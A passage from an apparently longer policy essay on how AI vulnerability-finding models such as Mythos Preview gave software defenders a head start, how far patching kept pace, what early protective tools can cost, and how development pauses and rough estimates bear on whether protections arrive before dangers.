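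No human defenders were watching the network, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

By April 2026, Anthropic had found that its model Mythos Preview was very good at spotting software flaws, and kept it from the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple and CrowdStrike, so that they could fix their software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes this as giving defenders "a head start". In June the company invited about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it predicted that many other companies would have similar models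 within 6 to 12 months.

In October, OpenAI also ran an unreleased model on the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The company found hundreds of exploitable flaws and began reporting them to the kernel's developers, starting with the most critical.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how long such a head start might last by comparing closed models with open ones, whose safeguards anyone can remove. The best open models of mid-2026 matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the newer gap also held for Mythos Preview, defenders had until some time between August and November. AISI warned that open models might not match the latest jump in closed models' abilities so quickly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that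 a later test found Chinese open models well behind.

### Whether defenders used the head start

Companies that could repair their own code used it quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), also says that Palo Alto Networks' latest release had over five times as many patches as usual. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with an average of about 100 a month the year before.

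Those fixes can't all be credited to early access. Anthropic's customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Owning the code and having staff to change it seems to have mattered at least as much.

Open-source software, which much of the internet relies on and volunteers often maintain, did much worse. By late May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Anthropic said so few flaws had been patched partly because the usual 90 days for fixing them had barely begun.

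That explanation had become less convincing by November. Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws of all severities on its public dashboard. It had reported 5,087 of them, and maintainers had patched 629. These figures are disputed. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, the security researcher Patrick Garrity found only 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger in September, when the dashboard showed 421. The ledger had 217 by November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on security flaws, but he was checking Anthropic's own records.

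On the dashboard's more favourable count, maintainers fixed about 100 flaws a month between September and November. At that pace, they would need more than three years to clear the other 4,458 reports. Many of those will turn out to be duplicates or harmless, and fixing may speed up, but clearing the backlog would still take far longer than a head start of 4 to 7 months.

A patch also protects nobody until people install it. In one case, an Anthropic employee reported a flaw that could let an outsider take over some Linux servers without logging in. The kernel's developers released a fix that changed four lines in mid-October, but an earlier edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that two major versions of Linux, Ubuntu and Red Hat, were still vulnerable on 31 October. The researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million potentially exposed servers and saw someone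 scanning the internet, apparently for this flaw.

Publishing a patch can even help attackers, who can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Google found at least one operation in which AI turns a newly released patch into a working attack with no human involved, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). To respond faster, Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished checking them. Other defenders are much slower. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency, is building an AI-powered national defence system that may take five years, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

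Garrity said in Open Source Security's *VulnCheck State of Exploitation* (2026) that the number of flaws attackers exploit hadn't grown year on year in the first half of 2026, although the number of known flaws had risen sharply. This is somewhat reassuring, but defenders had had Mythos Preview for less than three months of that period, and investigators often discover attacks late. Spies exploited one flaw in VMware's software for more than two months in the autumn before there was a fix. The steady figure could mean that the early fixes worked, that attackers were slow to adopt AI, or that many attacks remain undiscovered.

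The defenders got a lead, and some of them used it to fix weaknesses, but nobody has shown how many attacks this prevented. For open-source software, finding flaws was no longer the slow step. A funder who wanted to extend the lead would have done better to pay people to check reports, write patches and get them installed than to pay for another tool that finds flaws.

### What an early tool can cost

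The most serious objection is that work on an application may make advanced AI in general arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare for it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect negotiation tools to have very little of this effect, but accept that automated research, for example, could have a noticeable one. In such cases Forethought would weigh the benefit of getting the application earlier against the lost preparation time, and it expects the loss from forgoing useful applications to grow as AI does more of the world's important work.

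Suppose work on a tool makes it arrive three months early but also brings advanced AI forward by one day. The work is worthwhile unless a month of preparation is worth more than about 90 times as much as a month with the tool. If the work brings advanced AI forward by a month, it is worthwhile unless a month of preparation is worth more than three times as much.

The critic who argued with Christiano about RLHF would probably estimate a much greater loss of preparation time. ChatGPT was an application that made an existing kind of model easy to use, and the critic thought its release had sped up AI in general by 8 to 16 weeks. With an effect that large, a three-month speed-up fails the test if a month of preparation is worth more than about 0.8 to 1.6 times as much as a month with the tool. Under Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks, that threshold is between about 3 and 13.

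Few philanthropic tools will attract as much investment as ChatGPT did, so Forethought is probably right about software for treaty talks. The critic's worry applies more to the tools that look most valuable for AI safety. A system that automates safety research could also help with research that makes models more capable, and a model that is good at finding flaws in code is probably good at writing code.

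A protective tool can also do direct harm. OpenAI searched the Linux kernel and produced 948 working attacks for about $1,279 each. A well-known hacking contest has paid $20,000 for one of the same type. OpenAI used the results to help defenders, but a criminal with a similar model could have used such attacks to break in. Forethought also worries that tools for making binding commitments could let people lock in important choices before they know enough to choose well.

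The work also takes time from people who had other things to do. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He had examined 34 by early November, and 19 of those weren't security flaws. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A funder that counts only its own staff's time would miss this burden, because it falls on volunteers who already have little time.

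### If AI development slows down

OpenAI paused parts of its training in August and September 2026, and *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to pace its progress. Slower progress in general models would make some leads last longer. If all developers stopped for three months, a forecasting bot that would have stayed ahead of plain models for 9 months would stay ahead for 12.

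A pause helps a protective technology arrive before a dangerous one only if work on the protection can continue while the dangerous one is delayed. People can write and install patches without a new model, so three months in which attackers' models didn't improve would help as much as finishing the patches three months sooner. If both technologies depend on the next general model, a pause delays both and their order stays the same.

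A pause by a single company could shorten the head start. If the leading closed developers stopped for three months while open developers carried on at the same speed, a gap of 4 to 7 months would shrink to 1 to 4 months. Defenders would have less time with the next model before attackers had something similar. But open developers might also slow down if they learn a lot from the closed models.

If AI slows down, speeding up a protection can become either less or more useful, depending on how late the protection was going to be. Suppose an international agreement delays a danger by 12 months and leaves the protection on schedule. If the two were due together, the protection now has an 84 per cent chance of coming first, and a three-month speed-up adds 5 percentage points, compared with 10 without the agreement. If the protection was due 12 months after the danger, the agreement gives it an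 even chance of coming first, and the same speed-up adds 10 points instead of 7.

OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks. Even if every developer had joined it, and it had delayed only the danger, it would have changed a 50% chance by about 1.5 percentage points. A longer pause would need an agreement, which countries might accept more readily if they had reliable tools for checking each other's compliance.

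### One rough estimate

This calculation combines the illustrative figures for overtaking, displacement and ordering. In the example with steadily improving models, a team that started six months before its rival finished 2.7 months ahead. A displacement coefficient of 0.3 reduces that lead to about 1.9 months, if the lead shrinks in proportion. If the expected gap was zero, with a standard deviation of 12 months, the remaining lead raises the protection's chance of coming first from 50 to about 56 per cent.

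Changing one figure at a time shows which matters most:

| Figure changed | Less favourable value | Gain in percentage points | More favourable value | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead after overtaking | 0 months | 0 | 6 months | 14 |
| Displacement coefficient | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Standard deviation of the gap | 36 months | 2 | 3 months | 24 |
| Expected delay of the protection | 24 months | 1 | 0 months | 6 |

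Over these ranges, the standard deviation of the gap makes the biggest difference. A funder would therefore learn more from studying how closely a protection and its danger are linked than from refining its estimate of displacement. Strong crowding-in could matter as much. With a coefficient of −2, as in one of the defence examples, the gain would be 25 points, but a philanthropist's grant is unlikely to draw in that much private effort.

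Multiplying months in this way is crude. Losing 30 per cent of the effort to displacement needn't shorten the lead by 30 per cent. It could eliminate nearly all of the lead if too little effort remained for the project to work. The 2.7-month figure is already based on there being a rival, so reducing it again for displacement may count some of the same competition twice. The estimate also covers only the time until the tool arrives. If users then take nine months to adopt it and attackers need no time, the same 1.9 months raise the chance from 23 to 28 per cent.
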